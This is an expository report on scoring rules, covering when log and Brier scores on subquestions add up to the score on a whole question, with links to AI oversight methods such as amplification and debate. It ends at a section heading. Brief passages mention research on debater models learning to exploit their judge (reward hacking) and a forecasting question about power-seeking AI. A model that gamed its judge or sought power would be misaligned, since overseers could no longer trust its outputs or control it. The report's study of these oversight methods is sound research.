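# When scores on subquestions add up to a fair score for the whole question

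## What it means to grade a question in pieces

People often answer a large question by splitting it into smaller ones. An examiner who sets a long calculation may mark each line as well as the result, and a forecaster who has to judge a distant event may first put probabilities on the nearer events that lead up to it. The grades on the parts may not add up to the grade the whole answer would have earned, and the two methods of grading may favour different people. The theory of scoring rules, the branch of statistics concerned with grading probabilities, supplies most of the tools for working out when the two methods agree. The problem now also arises in practice in AI research, where people who cannot check a system's whole answer can often check parts of it.

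### One question, two ways to grade it

Suppose a bill is before a parliament with two chambers. The *whole question*, the one people ultimately care about, is whether the bill will pass both chambers. Its two *pieces* are whether the lower chamber will pass the bill (event A) and, if it does, whether the upper chamber will pass it too (event B).

Suppose a forecaster gives the bill a 75 percent chance of passing the lower chamber, so P(A) = 0.75, and a 40 percent chance of passing the upper chamber if it passes the lower. The second number is a *conditional probability*, written P(B given A), which means the probability of B if A happens. It can differ from the probability of B alone, because the result of the first vote may influence the second. Multiplying the two numbers gives the *joint probability*, P(A and B), the probability that both happen. Here it is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

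Once parliament has voted, an overseer can grade this forecaster once, by comparing the 0.30 with the bill's final outcome, or twice, by comparing the 0.75 with the result of the first vote and the 0.40 with the result of the second. If the lower chamber rejects the bill, there is no second vote, so the overseer can't grade the 0.40.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* presents the same choice using a light that flashes red, green or blue. A player can put 60 percent on green for the first flash and then 25 percent on blue for the second, or put 15 percent on the sequence green-then-blue. Yudkowsky requires the player's total score to be the same either way.

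The forecaster's numbers 0.75, 0.40 and 0.30 are *coherent*, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. Someone who kept the first two numbers but gave the bill a 0.50 chance of clearing both chambers would be incoherent, and grading their pieces would mean grading a different opinion from the one in their whole answer.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The two most widely used are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

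The *Brier score*, introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the bill passes both chambers, the forecaster who said 0.30 scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it fails, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Some authors sum the squared differences over every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, this just doubles the score.

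The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −ln 0.30, or about 1.204, if the bill clears both chambers, and −ln 0.70, or about 0.357, if it fails. A forecaster who was certain scores zero if right and infinity if wrong. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considers the infinite score a drawback for beginners who are practising, since a single reckless guess can leave them with a total they can't recover from. By contrast, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

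Both scores, like every "score" in this report, are losses, so lower is better. For a "reward" or "payment", higher is better. The literature uses both conventions for scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have the forecaster maximise the score, while Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work minimises it.

A scoring rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, averaging over the outcomes according to that belief. It is *strictly proper* if no other statement does as well. The log score and the Brier score, for which lower is better, are both strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.30 chance and says so expects a Brier score of 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 0.50 instead raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0 raises it to 0.30.

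Many natural-looking rules fail this test. In Yudkowsky's example, an experimenter lets a player spread a dollar of play money over three colours, then pays out in real money the amount on the colour that flashes. If red comes up six times in ten and the other colours twice each, a player who spreads the dollar in those proportions earns 44 cents a round on average, while one who puts the whole dollar on red earns 60. So although the payment seems to reward accuracy, it gives the player a reason to overstate the chance of red.

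Properness gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe, but it doesn't determine how forecasters who are all somewhat wrong should rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities comes out ahead in the long run under any proper rule, but two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. This can happen with a single question, and splitting the question adds another choice that can affect the order.

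### Three demands on the grades

Someone who calls it fair to grade in pieces may mean any of three things.

The simplest is **equal totals**, meaning that for every outcome, the scores on the pieces sum to the score on the whole. *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* (Smith and Bickel, 2020) calls scoring rules with this property *additive*. If the bill clears both chambers, the log scores on the pieces are 0.288 and 0.916, which sum to the whole forecast's score of 1.204. The Brier scores on the pieces are 0.0625 and 0.36, which sum to 0.4225, but the whole forecast scores 0.49.

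The log totals match for every outcome only if the whole forecast gives a probability for each of the bill's three possible endings: 0.25 for defeat in the lower chamber, 0.45 for defeat in the upper and 0.30 for passage. A yes-or-no grade on the whole question treats the two defeats as the same outcome, even though the pieces distinguish them.

Equal totals matter most when different people face the question in different forms. Greenberg imagines one forecaster who predicts two unrelated events separately and another who predicts only the pair, giving it the product of the first forecaster's two probabilities. If both forecasters are right, the log score gives them the same total. Under a rule that is not additive, one could score better just because of how the organiser worded the question.

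A tournament organiser may care only about **equal rankings**, meaning that both ways of grading put the answerers in the same order, even if the totals differ. Organisers usually rank forecasters by the sum or average of their scores on separate questions. Smith and Bickel show that, under some common rules, this order can differ from the one that scoring the joint forecasts would give. The same problem can arise when a company chooses between two AI systems by their marks for individual steps.

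The third demand is for **unchanged incentives**, meaning that the answer that scores best on the pieces also scores best on the whole. This matters whenever grades shape behaviour, as they do directly in machine learning, where training pushes a system towards whatever earns the most reward. If the incentive is faulty, the system can learn to give the wrong kind of answer, whereas a ranking error in a tournament gives the prize to the wrong person.

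Equal totals are the strictest demand. If every piece gets a grade and the answers are coherent, they guarantee equal rankings and unchanged incentives as well. Otherwise the demands come apart:

- Rankings can agree while totals differ. Doubling every score on the whole question leaves everyone in the same place.
- Incentives can agree while rankings differ. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) builds a proper score for a whole forecast by adding proper scores for its parts, so Brier scores favour honesty with or without the split, but two mistaken forecasters may still change places.
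- Rankings can agree while incentives differ. Suppose the overseer grades the pieces by the log score but pays, for the whole, a sum equal to the probability given to the ending that occurred. On any one bill the order is the same, because taking logarithms preserves order, yet the payment rewards exaggeration just as the bets on the red light did.
- Totals can agree on paper while incentives fail. An overseer who uses the log score but only ever grades the forecast for the first vote gives the forecaster no reason to think about the second.

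### Where the problem arises

Grading a question in pieces is attractive when an overseer can judge the pieces but not the whole answer. People have worked on this at some length in three settings.

The first is long-range forecasting. A *question tree* is a set of forecasting questions in which forecasters answer later questions assuming particular outcomes of earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, built such trees about the dangers of AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI will help cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which was the "ultimate question". The interviewees then named nearer-term events that would shift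 this probability substantially and that they thought at least 10 percent likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had occurred. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with definite criteria. One asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI that has been seeking power, at a cost of more than $5 million.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the ultimate question to the public along with four of the nearer ones. It also has four "conditional pairs", one for each nearer event, in which forecasters estimate how likely the catastrophe is if the event happens and if it does not. The series closes in July 2100, so an organiser who wants to know within a decade or two which forecasters are worth listening to can score only the pieces.

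In the second setting, the difficulty is size and skill. *Factored cognition* means solving a task by splitting it into subquestions, having different workers (people or machines) answer them separately, and combining the answers. The idea grew out of a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the research group Ought developed it into a programme of experiments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its reply seems instant. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. After two rounds, there are ten thousand workers at the lowest level, most of whom don't know the original question.

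Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, uses such a hierarchy to train AI. A system learns to imitate people doing the small tasks, and applying it repeatedly extends what it can do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes amplification as a way to get a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. A human overseer can assess any one of ten thousand contributions but could never retrace them all. A 2022 primer from Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those where people supervise the individual steps of reasoning to those where they supervise only the final result. People often grade a step as right or wrong instead of scoring a probability, but one can still ask whether good grades on the steps go with a good grade on the result.

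Somebody also has to choose the steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses recursive reward modelling, a method closely related to amplification, in which AI helpers trained on simpler problems assist with harder ones. According to the paper, the difficulty is deciding which simpler problems to use.

*Debate* is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge checks a small part of the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it up as a zero-sum game. Two systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human decides which of them said the most useful true things. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in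 time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not survey every consideration for and against each place, because the debaters follow a single line of argument down to a point the judge can settle. The hope is that a lie anywhere in the larger argument would have given the opponent a better line to follow.

Researchers are still studying whether trained systems behave this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of which answers are correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on training with feedback from other AI systems, warns that current models trained as debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

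Irving and colleagues also give an example in which the question divides exactly into pieces. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, Bob again picks the part he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge could not have counted the primes, but only has to check a few sums and whether that one number is prime. The result decides who wins the debate about the whole count.

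## Why the log score adds up

In the example of the bill, the log scores on the two votes summed to the score on the whole question. They do so for any coherent forecast, because a joint probability is a product and logarithms turn products into sums:

−ln P(A and B) = −ln [P(A) × P(B given A)] = −ln P(A) − ln P(B given A)

The left side is the score on the whole question, and the two terms on the right are the scores on the pieces. In the flashing-light example from *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, putting 60 percent on green scores 0.511, and putting 25 percent on blue scores 1.386. These sum to 1.897, the score for putting 15 percent on the sequence.

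A third flash would add a third term, and so on for any number of pieces. The order of the split doesn't matter, because P(A and B) also equals P(B) times P(A given B). Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit. Yudkowsky sometimes uses base 2, where the unit is the *bit* and assigning 25 percent to the outcome that happened loses 2 bits.

Greenberg mentions a betting interpretation, in which the log score measures the satisfaction of a gambler who values money by its logarithm. Suppose she bets all her money at fixed odds, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to her probabilities. Each round multiplies her wealth by an amount proportional to the probability she gave the outcome that occurred. A single bet on the pair of outcomes, at the combined odds, leaves her exactly as rich as two separate rounds.

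### Working backwards from additivity

Yudkowsky's argument runs in the other direction. It starts from the demand for equal totals and concludes that only a logarithm can meet it. The argument depends on the score being *local*, which means that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Write s(p) for the score when that probability is p. If a forecaster gave r to the first piece and t to the second, equal totals require

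s(rt) = s(r) + s(t)

for every r and t between 0 and 1.

Suppose the score for a probability of one half is some number k. The equation then gives 2k for one quarter, 3k for one eighth, and so on. The square root of one half, about 0.7071, has to score k/2 because multiplying it by itself gives one half. Powers and roots together determine the score for probabilities arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. If s is continuous, the only way to fill the gaps is s(p) = −c ln p, where c = k/ln 2. The constant c sets the unit and has to be positive. If c were zero, the score would still be additive, but it would be useless because everyone would score zero on everything.

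The equation has to hold for every pair of probabilities, so a single example can mislead. In Yudkowsky's example, the squared errors also happen to add up (0.40² + 0.75² = 0.7225 = 0.85²), but they don't with the bill's probabilities.

If s need not be continuous, the equation alone doesn't imply that s is a logarithm. In 1905 the mathematician Georg Hamel proved that equations of this kind have infinitely many other solutions if one accepts the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory. These solutions are discontinuous and take arbitrarily large positive and negative values on any interval of probabilities, however short. Yudkowsky doesn't state continuity as an assumption, but he requires the rule to be proper, which excludes Hamel's functions.

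To see why, take two people, one who believes an event has probability p and one who believes it has probability q. Under a proper rule, neither can expect to do better by giving the other's answer. This gives two inequalities, and adding them shows that s(p) − s(1 − p), the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, never rises as p rises. When p is below one half, additivity makes this difference equal to s(p/(1 − p)), because p is the product of p/(1 − p) and 1 − p. As p goes from 0 to one half, p/(1 − p) takes every value from 0 to 1. So s never rises as the probability rises, which means it can't be one of Hamel's functions, since those go up and down on every interval.

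Additivity also fixes the zero point of the scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a proper rule stays proper when a constant is added to it. But if an organiser adds a fixed bonus to every score, splitting one question into two doubles the total bonus, so the rule is no longer additive.

### Other routes to the logarithm

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, derived the log score without requiring additivity. They wanted to grade exams in which students put a probability on each possible answer. For questions with two answers, they found a practically unlimited number of proper rules. With more than two, the log score is, apart from changes of unit, the only proper rule that is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the correct answer.

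*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. A forecaster reports her true probabilities for three outcomes, then considers moving a little probability from the second outcome to the first. If honesty is optimal, a tiny move leaves her expected score unchanged, so p₁ times the slope of the scoring function s at p₁ equals p₂ times its slope at p₂. The third outcome can take the remaining probability, so this holds for any p₁ and p₂ that sum to less than 1. Probability times slope is therefore the same number everywhere, which makes the slope of s proportional to 1/p and s a logarithm.

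With only two outcomes, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so the condition only links each probability to its complement. The Brier score satisfies it because its slope at p is −2(1 − p), and multiplying by p gives −2p(1 − p), which is the same for p and 1 − p. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) also states the requirement of more than two outcomes.

The 1966 proof requires the score to have a slope at every point. McCutcheon shows that it is enough for the loss always to fall as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. He also shows that this condition isn't enough when there are only two outcomes, using a version of the Brier score with added penalties. The penalty is 3 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below one third, 1 if she gave it between one third and two thirds, and zero above that. If she believes an event has probability p, she expects a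 penalty of 3p for an answer in the bottom third, 1 for the middle third and 3(1 − p) for the top third. The expected penalty is always lowest in the third that contains her true belief, so the rule is proper even though it jumps twice, but it isn't additive.

These results rely heavily on locality, which raises the question of why a score should be local at all. McCutcheon's best argument for locality concerns subquestions that never get tested. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both the coin and the die may be biased. Amy and Beatrice each give heads 70 percent, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a one in three chance of landing six, while Beatrice thinks the chance is one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy and Beatrice agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die, so their log scores are equal, but the Brier score, summed over the three possible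 outcomes, is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice.

*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* relaxes locality by letting the score also depend on the probabilities of "neighbouring" outcomes, which allows proper rules other than the log score. Parry (2016), in *Extensive scoring rules*, constructs rules of this wider kind whose scores add up when the outcomes are independent. That property is weaker than additivity as used here, because the pieces of a question usually depend on each other, as the two votes on the bill do.

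*Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010) takes additivity, locality and strict properness as axioms and derives the log score from them. Benedetti wrote for weather forecasters and concedes that most of the results were far from new, but says that the weather community was still resisting them. The log score is the only rule that Smith and Bickel call "strongly additive". A theorem by the economist Robin Hanson also gives it a special place in prediction markets.

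Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, use the same three axioms in econometrics. They call the requirement of equal totals "aggregation coherence". Someone who predicts a continent and then a country within it should get the same total as someone who predicts the country directly. They want this because economic data come at different levels of detail. One survey records exact incomes and another records brackets, and a comparison of two forecasters shouldn't depend on which survey the analyst used. In their numerical example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst groups the last two together. If the second outcome occurs, the log score for predicting it directly is 1.204, which equals 0.693 for the group plus 0.511 for the outcome within it.

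Polson and Zantedeschi's theorem holds, but their proof contains a faulty step. They take a question with two outcomes, derive the condition that links each probability to its complement, and conclude that the slope of the score must be proportional to 1/p. That doesn't follow, since the Brier score meets the same condition. Adding a third outcome, as Shuford and colleagues do, would complete the proof. So would the equation s(rt) = s(r) + s(t), which Polson and Zantedeschi use only afterwards, to check the formula they believe they have already derived.

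### Expected error on the pieces

Because the log scores add up for every outcome, they also add up on average. The average log score of a forecaster whose probabilities are correct is the *Shannon entropy* of the question, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the possible outcomes. *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) gives the average score as negative entropy because it treats scores as rewards.

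McCutcheon illustrates the idea with a guessing game. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the number is above 512 halves the possibilities and yields 1 bit of information, so ten such questions are enough. A riskier player might first ask whether the number is above 256. A "no" yields 2 bits, but the likelier "yes" yields only 0.415, for an average of 0.811. The later questions must then supply an average of 9.189 bits instead of 9, and the total is again 10. The choice of first question changes how the 10 bits are divided between that question and the later ones, but not the total.

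By the *chain rule for entropy*, the entropy of the whole is the entropy of the first piece plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for the bill, 0.75 for the first vote and 0.40 for the second, are correct. The entropy of the first vote is 0.562 and that of the second is 0.673. The second vote takes place three times in four, so it contributes 0.75 × 0.673 = 0.505. The sum, 1.067, is the entropy of the bill's three possible endings.

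A forecaster who states the wrong probabilities loses more on average than the entropy of the true distribution. Bickel (2009), in *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, splits a student's expected loss into the entropy of her beliefs and the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities she states are from those she believes. The same formula works with true probabilities in place of beliefs. If P is the true distribution and Q the stated one, the divergence is the sum over outcomes of P × ln(P/Q), which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

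The divergence has its own chain rule. For the bill,

error on the whole = error on the first vote + P(A) × error on the second vote

where each "error" is a divergence and P(A) is the true probability of the bill passing the lower chamber. More generally, one averages the error on the second piece over the answers to the first, weighting by their true probabilities.

As a result, mistakes on different pieces can't cancel. Suppose the true probabilities are still 0.75 and 0.40, but a rival forecaster says 0.60 and 0.50, which is too low for the lower chamber and too high for the upper. The product is 0.30, which is correct, so an overseer who grades only whether the bill passes both chambers will find no error on average. On the pieces, the divergences are 0.050 and 0.020, which gives 0.050 + 0.75 × 0.020 = 0.065. The overseer gets the same 0.065 by grading the rival's forecast for the three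 endings, because the rival puts too much probability on defeat in the lower chamber and too little on defeat in the upper.

*Entropy and Belief Networks* considers a forecaster who knows the correct probabilities for parts of a question but not for the whole. For example, she may know the joint probabilities of the first and second of three successive events, and of the second and third. To combine them, she assumes that the first event affects the third only through the second. If this is false, someone who knew the joint probabilities of all three events would get a better expected score. But her own expected log score doesn't depend on how the first and third events are really connected. It equals the entropy of the first pair plus the entropy of the second pair, minus the entropy of the middle event, which would otherwise be counted twice. The logarithm again turns a product into a sum,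 and each term depends only on probabilities she already has right.

### Language models as an example

Developers use this arithmetic to train language models. A language model works through a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability it gives to the whole text is the product of the conditional probabilities it gives to the tokens in the text. If a model gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token text, it gives 0.09 to the text. The log scores on the tokens are 0.693, 1.609 and 0.105, which sum to 2.408, the score on the text. So training a model to predict the next token also trains it to assign probabilities to whole texts.

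*Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) takes the decomposition further, using artificial languages generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings out of smaller parts. A model's expected loss is the entropy of the language, which no model can get below, plus the model's divergence from the language. The paper proves that this divergence is a sum of divergences over the parts of the grammar. For example, if every sentence has a fixed opening, then a phrase that can vary, then a fixed ending, the model's total divergence is its divergence on the opening, plus its divergence on the phrase given the opening, plus its divergence on the ending given both.

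Schulz and colleagues show that one can test a model on each kind of phrase by itself, weight the results by how often the phrase occurs, and get the right total if the model predicts the phrase in the same way wherever it appears. Their small models did so after openings of increasing length, but not after deeply nested ones. If the predictions change with context, one has to grade the phrase in context. Similarly, the forecast for the upper chamber has to assume that the lower chamber has passed the bill. A forecast made without that assumption answers a different question, and adding its score may not give the right total.

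### The unlimited penalty

The most common objection to the log score is that the loss has no upper limit. Shuford and colleagues raised this themselves in 1966, in a passage McCutcheon quotes: "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is extremely improbable. He also thought the score was too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is usually no good reason to say one in 100,000 instead of one in ten billion.

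Any local score that is additive has no upper limit on its penalties. Suppose the penalty for assigning probability one half to what happened is k. Assigning one half to what happened on each of n pieces then gives a total penalty of nk. Because the score is additive, assigning the whole sequence a probability of one half to the power n must give the same penalty, which exceeds any limit when n is large enough.

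McCutcheon answers that an infinite loss is fair, because someone who gave an event zero probability would accept unlimited bets against it and lose them all. The losses are manageable for probabilities above zero. A forecaster who gives a probability of one in a trillion to an event that then happens loses about 40 bits, or 27.6 in the units used here. The score's sensitivity to tiny probabilities also doesn't matter much on average. If a coin has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge, a forecaster who says one in ten billion raises her expected loss by only about 0.0001. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests using the log score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability is important, because it gives the forecaster a reason to think hard before naming either.

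Tiny probabilities also arise when a question has many pieces, and additivity helps there. McCutcheon's example is a knockout tournament with 64 players. It has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results, about nine billion billion. The most likely set might have a chance of around one in a billion. A forecaster couldn't sensibly estimate such a small probability directly, but she can give a probability for each match once she knows who is playing, and the sum of her 63 log scores is her score on the entire tournament. Calculating a Brier score over all the possible sets of results would require her probability for every one of them.

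Bickel describes how some university courses on decision analysis have dealt with the infinite loss. Students put probabilities on four possible answers to each exam question and receive a log score, rescaled so that a perfect paper earns 100 and an even spread of probabilities earns 0. Students who fear the infinite loss can sign a "safe harbor statement", which replaces any zero they write with a small number of their choice, such as 0.001. Over five semesters, 1,030 students gave 61,800 probabilities. These matched the actual frequencies well except above 90 percent, where students were overconfident, and one very confident student finished with a score of −50.

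Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, tested psychology students using a truncated log score, which caps the loss. They credit the score to Shuford and colleagues and found it more reliable than marking answers right or wrong. Each item was a separate question, so the item scores didn't have to add up to the score on a larger question.

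A cap on the loss can stop the losses on subquestions from adding up to the loss on the whole question. Suppose an organiser scores any probability below 1 percent as 1 percent, so that nobody can lose more than 4.61 on a question. A forecaster gives 2 percent to the event in each of two subquestions, and both events happen. She loses 3.91 on each, for a total of 7.82. If the organiser had asked about the pair as one question, she would have given it 0.04 percent and lost only 4.61. Everyone who gave the pair less than 1 percent would have tied with her, including someone who thought it a hundred times less likely than she did.

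The cap also makes the rule improper, even on a single piece. It was meant to protect people from the consequences of overconfidence, but it can lead forecasters to overstate their confidence to lower their expected loss. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2 percent chance expects to lose 0.098 if she reports 2 percent. If she reports zero, she loses 4.61 in the 2 percent of cases where the event happens and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.092.

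An organiser can avoid both problems by limiting the probabilities instead of the loss. Forecasters have to stay between 1 and 99 percent on every piece, and the organiser multiplies each forecaster's answers to get the forecast for the whole, which may fall below 1 percent. The totals then match again, at 7.82 in the example. Someone who believes an event has a 2 percent chance still does best by saying 2 percent, though someone who believes 0.5 percent does best by saying 1 percent. The largest possible loss is 4.61 for one piece and 46 for ten.

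## How the Brier score changes with the way a question is split

The Brier score avoids the infinite losses of the log score, but the Brier scores on the pieces of a question usually don't add up to the score on the whole. Both the total and the ranking of forecasters can change with how the organiser splits the question. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, as long as the organiser fixes the question tree in advance and forecasters can't influence which of its questions come up.

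### Honesty on a fixed tree

A forecaster deciding what to say can write her expected total as

expected total = sum over the pieces of P(piece comes up) × expected score on the piece if it comes up

She can't change the first factor. If the score is proper, reporting her true conditional probability minimises the second factor, so honest reporting minimises every term and therefore the total.

Suppose a forecaster gives the bill a 0.75 chance of passing the lower chamber and, if it passes there, a 0.40 chance of passing the upper. If she reports these probabilities, her expected Brier score is 0.1875 on the first vote and 0.24 on the second if it takes place, for an expected total of 0.1875 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.3675. Reporting 0.50 for the upper chamber would raise the expected total to 0.375, and changing her report for the lower chamber could not offset the increase.

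Dawid and Musio (2014) call a total of this kind a *composite score* in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. Each piece can be conditional or unconditional and can have its own proper rule. The total is strictly proper if every piece has a strictly proper rule and the forecasts for the pieces together determine the forecast for the whole. The organiser can also multiply each piece's score by a positive weight, as long as the forecasters' answers don't affect the weights.

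A subquestion that doesn't arise adds nothing to the total score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2008) use the same convention when they define a conditional forecast through a contract that is worth nothing if the condition fails. Under this convention, a forecaster who is certain the lower chamber will reject the bill has no reason to think about the upper chamber, since she expects the same total whatever she forecasts for it.

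The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected total score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a 1971 calculation in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes an event has a 0.90 chance does best under a quadratic rule by reporting about 0.64. Bickel found that this distortion is minor in many situations and usually smallest under the log score.

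### Three ways to grade, three winners

Properness leaves open how large the penalty for each mistake should be, and with the Brier score the penalty depends on how the question is split. Suppose three people make forecasts about the bill, and it then passes both chambers.

| Forecaster | Lower chamber | Upper chamber, if lower passes | Both | Brier, two votes added | Brier, pass or fail | Brier, three endings | Log score |
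|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.875 | 1.386 |
| David | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.261 | 0.514 | 0.546 | 0.964 | 1.343 |
| Erin | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.520 | 0.578 | 0.867 | 1.427 |

The "three endings" column shows the sum of the squared differences for defeat in the lower chamber, defeat in the upper chamber and passage. The log score gives the same total in all three cases, so it has only one column.

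Each way of using the Brier score produces a different winner. Carol wins if the organiser adds the scores for the two votes. David's forecast for the upper chamber was off by 0.71, which gives a squared error of 0.504, more than Carol's total for both votes. David wins if the organiser scores only whether the bill passed, because multiplying his two probabilities gives the highest probability of passage. Erin wins if the organiser scores the three endings, even though she gave the actual result the lowest probability, because she divided the rest almost evenly between the two defeats, 0.40 and 0.36, while David put 0.639 on defeat in the upper chamber.

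The order can also reverse in the long run. Suppose many bills each have a true chance of 0.10 of passing the lower chamber and, if they get there, 0.50 of passing the upper. Frank always says 0.15 and 0.50, and Grace always says 0.10 and 0.70. If we count the squared errors for both yes and no on each vote, to match the scale used for the three endings, Frank's mistake adds an average of 0.005 to his total on the votes and Grace's adds 0.008 to hers. On the endings, Frank's mistake adds 0.00375 and Grace's adds only 0.0008. Frank therefore does better on the votes but worse on the endings, however many bills there are. The log score puts Grace ahead both ways, with an average extra loss of 0.0087 to Frank's 0.0109.

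Under such rules, as Smith and Bickel conclude, a ranking reflects the scoring procedure as well as the forecasts and the outcome.

### Splitting more finely

The Brier score depends on the number of pieces as well as their content. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.25, the organiser splits the event into equally probable steps that must all happen, and they all do.

| Number of steps | Probability for each step | Total Brier score | Total log score |
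|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.386 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.343 | 1.386 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.168 | 1.386 |

With a hundred steps, the Brier total would be 0.019. When the number of steps, n, is large, the probability for each step is about 1.386/n below 1. The square of that gap is about 1.92/n², so the n squares add up to about 1.92/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Under the log score, each step adds almost exactly 1.386/n, so the total stays the same.

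If a step fails, finer splitting raises the total instead. Someone who gave the whole event a probability of 0.25 scores 0.0625 when it doesn't happen. With ten steps, the step that fails adds 0.758 by itself. Failure is more likely than success here, so splitting also raises the average total. If 0.25 is correct, an honest forecaster expects 0.1875 on the undivided question and 0.653 on the ten steps. An organiser therefore can't compare the Brier totals of two people who answered the same question in different forms.

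Splitting also changes how much a mistake adds to the Brier score. Suppose the true chance is 0.25 and a forecaster says 0.50, with the error spread evenly over the steps. The mistake adds an average of 0.0625 on the undivided question and 0.023 with ten steps, and the amount keeps falling towards zero as the number of steps grows. Splitting has little effect on the log score's average penalty for the same mistake, which is 0.131 on the undivided question and 0.145 with ten steps.

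In a question tree, a finely split branch can therefore have too little influence on the ranking. The penalty for the same overall mistake is about a third as large on a branch with ten steps as on a branch with a single question. People who design trees usually split the branches they understand best or care about most, so they may unintentionally reduce the weight of those branches.

An organiser could multiply the scores on the finely split branch by a fixed weight. This keeps the rule proper but doesn't restore equal totals. To match the undivided question, the weight would have to be about 3.4 if all ten steps happen and about 0.08 if the first step fails.

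### Branches that never happened

A Brier score over all the endings of a question equals 1, minus twice the probability given to the actual ending, plus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum includes probabilities for branches that events never reached. This is why Amy and Beatrice, in McCutcheon's example, got different Brier scores for their opinions about a die that nobody rolled. When the organiser grades piece by piece instead, the total depends only on the forecasts along the path that events took.

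Bickel notes that on a question with more than two possible answers, someone can give the correct answer a higher probability than a rival does and still get a worse quadratic score. Students would probably think this unfair in an exam. This reversal can't happen on a single yes-or-no question, because the probability of one answer determines that of the other.

Bickel also measured how far rankings by the quadratic score differ from rankings by the log score. For the 1,030 decision analysis students, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) was between 0.906 and 0.999 on single questions and 0.991 on whole exams. In a 1970 experiment, 72 people forecast stock prices, and the correlations in ten sessions were between 0.768 and 0.938. These figures compare two rules applied to the same questions, so they don't measure the effect of splitting. They suggest that the two rules produce mostly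 similar rankings when people answer many questions, though individuals can still change places. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers applied a wider range of proper rules to forecasts of world events and found that their conclusions varied greatly with the rule.

### The chain rule for Tsallis entropy

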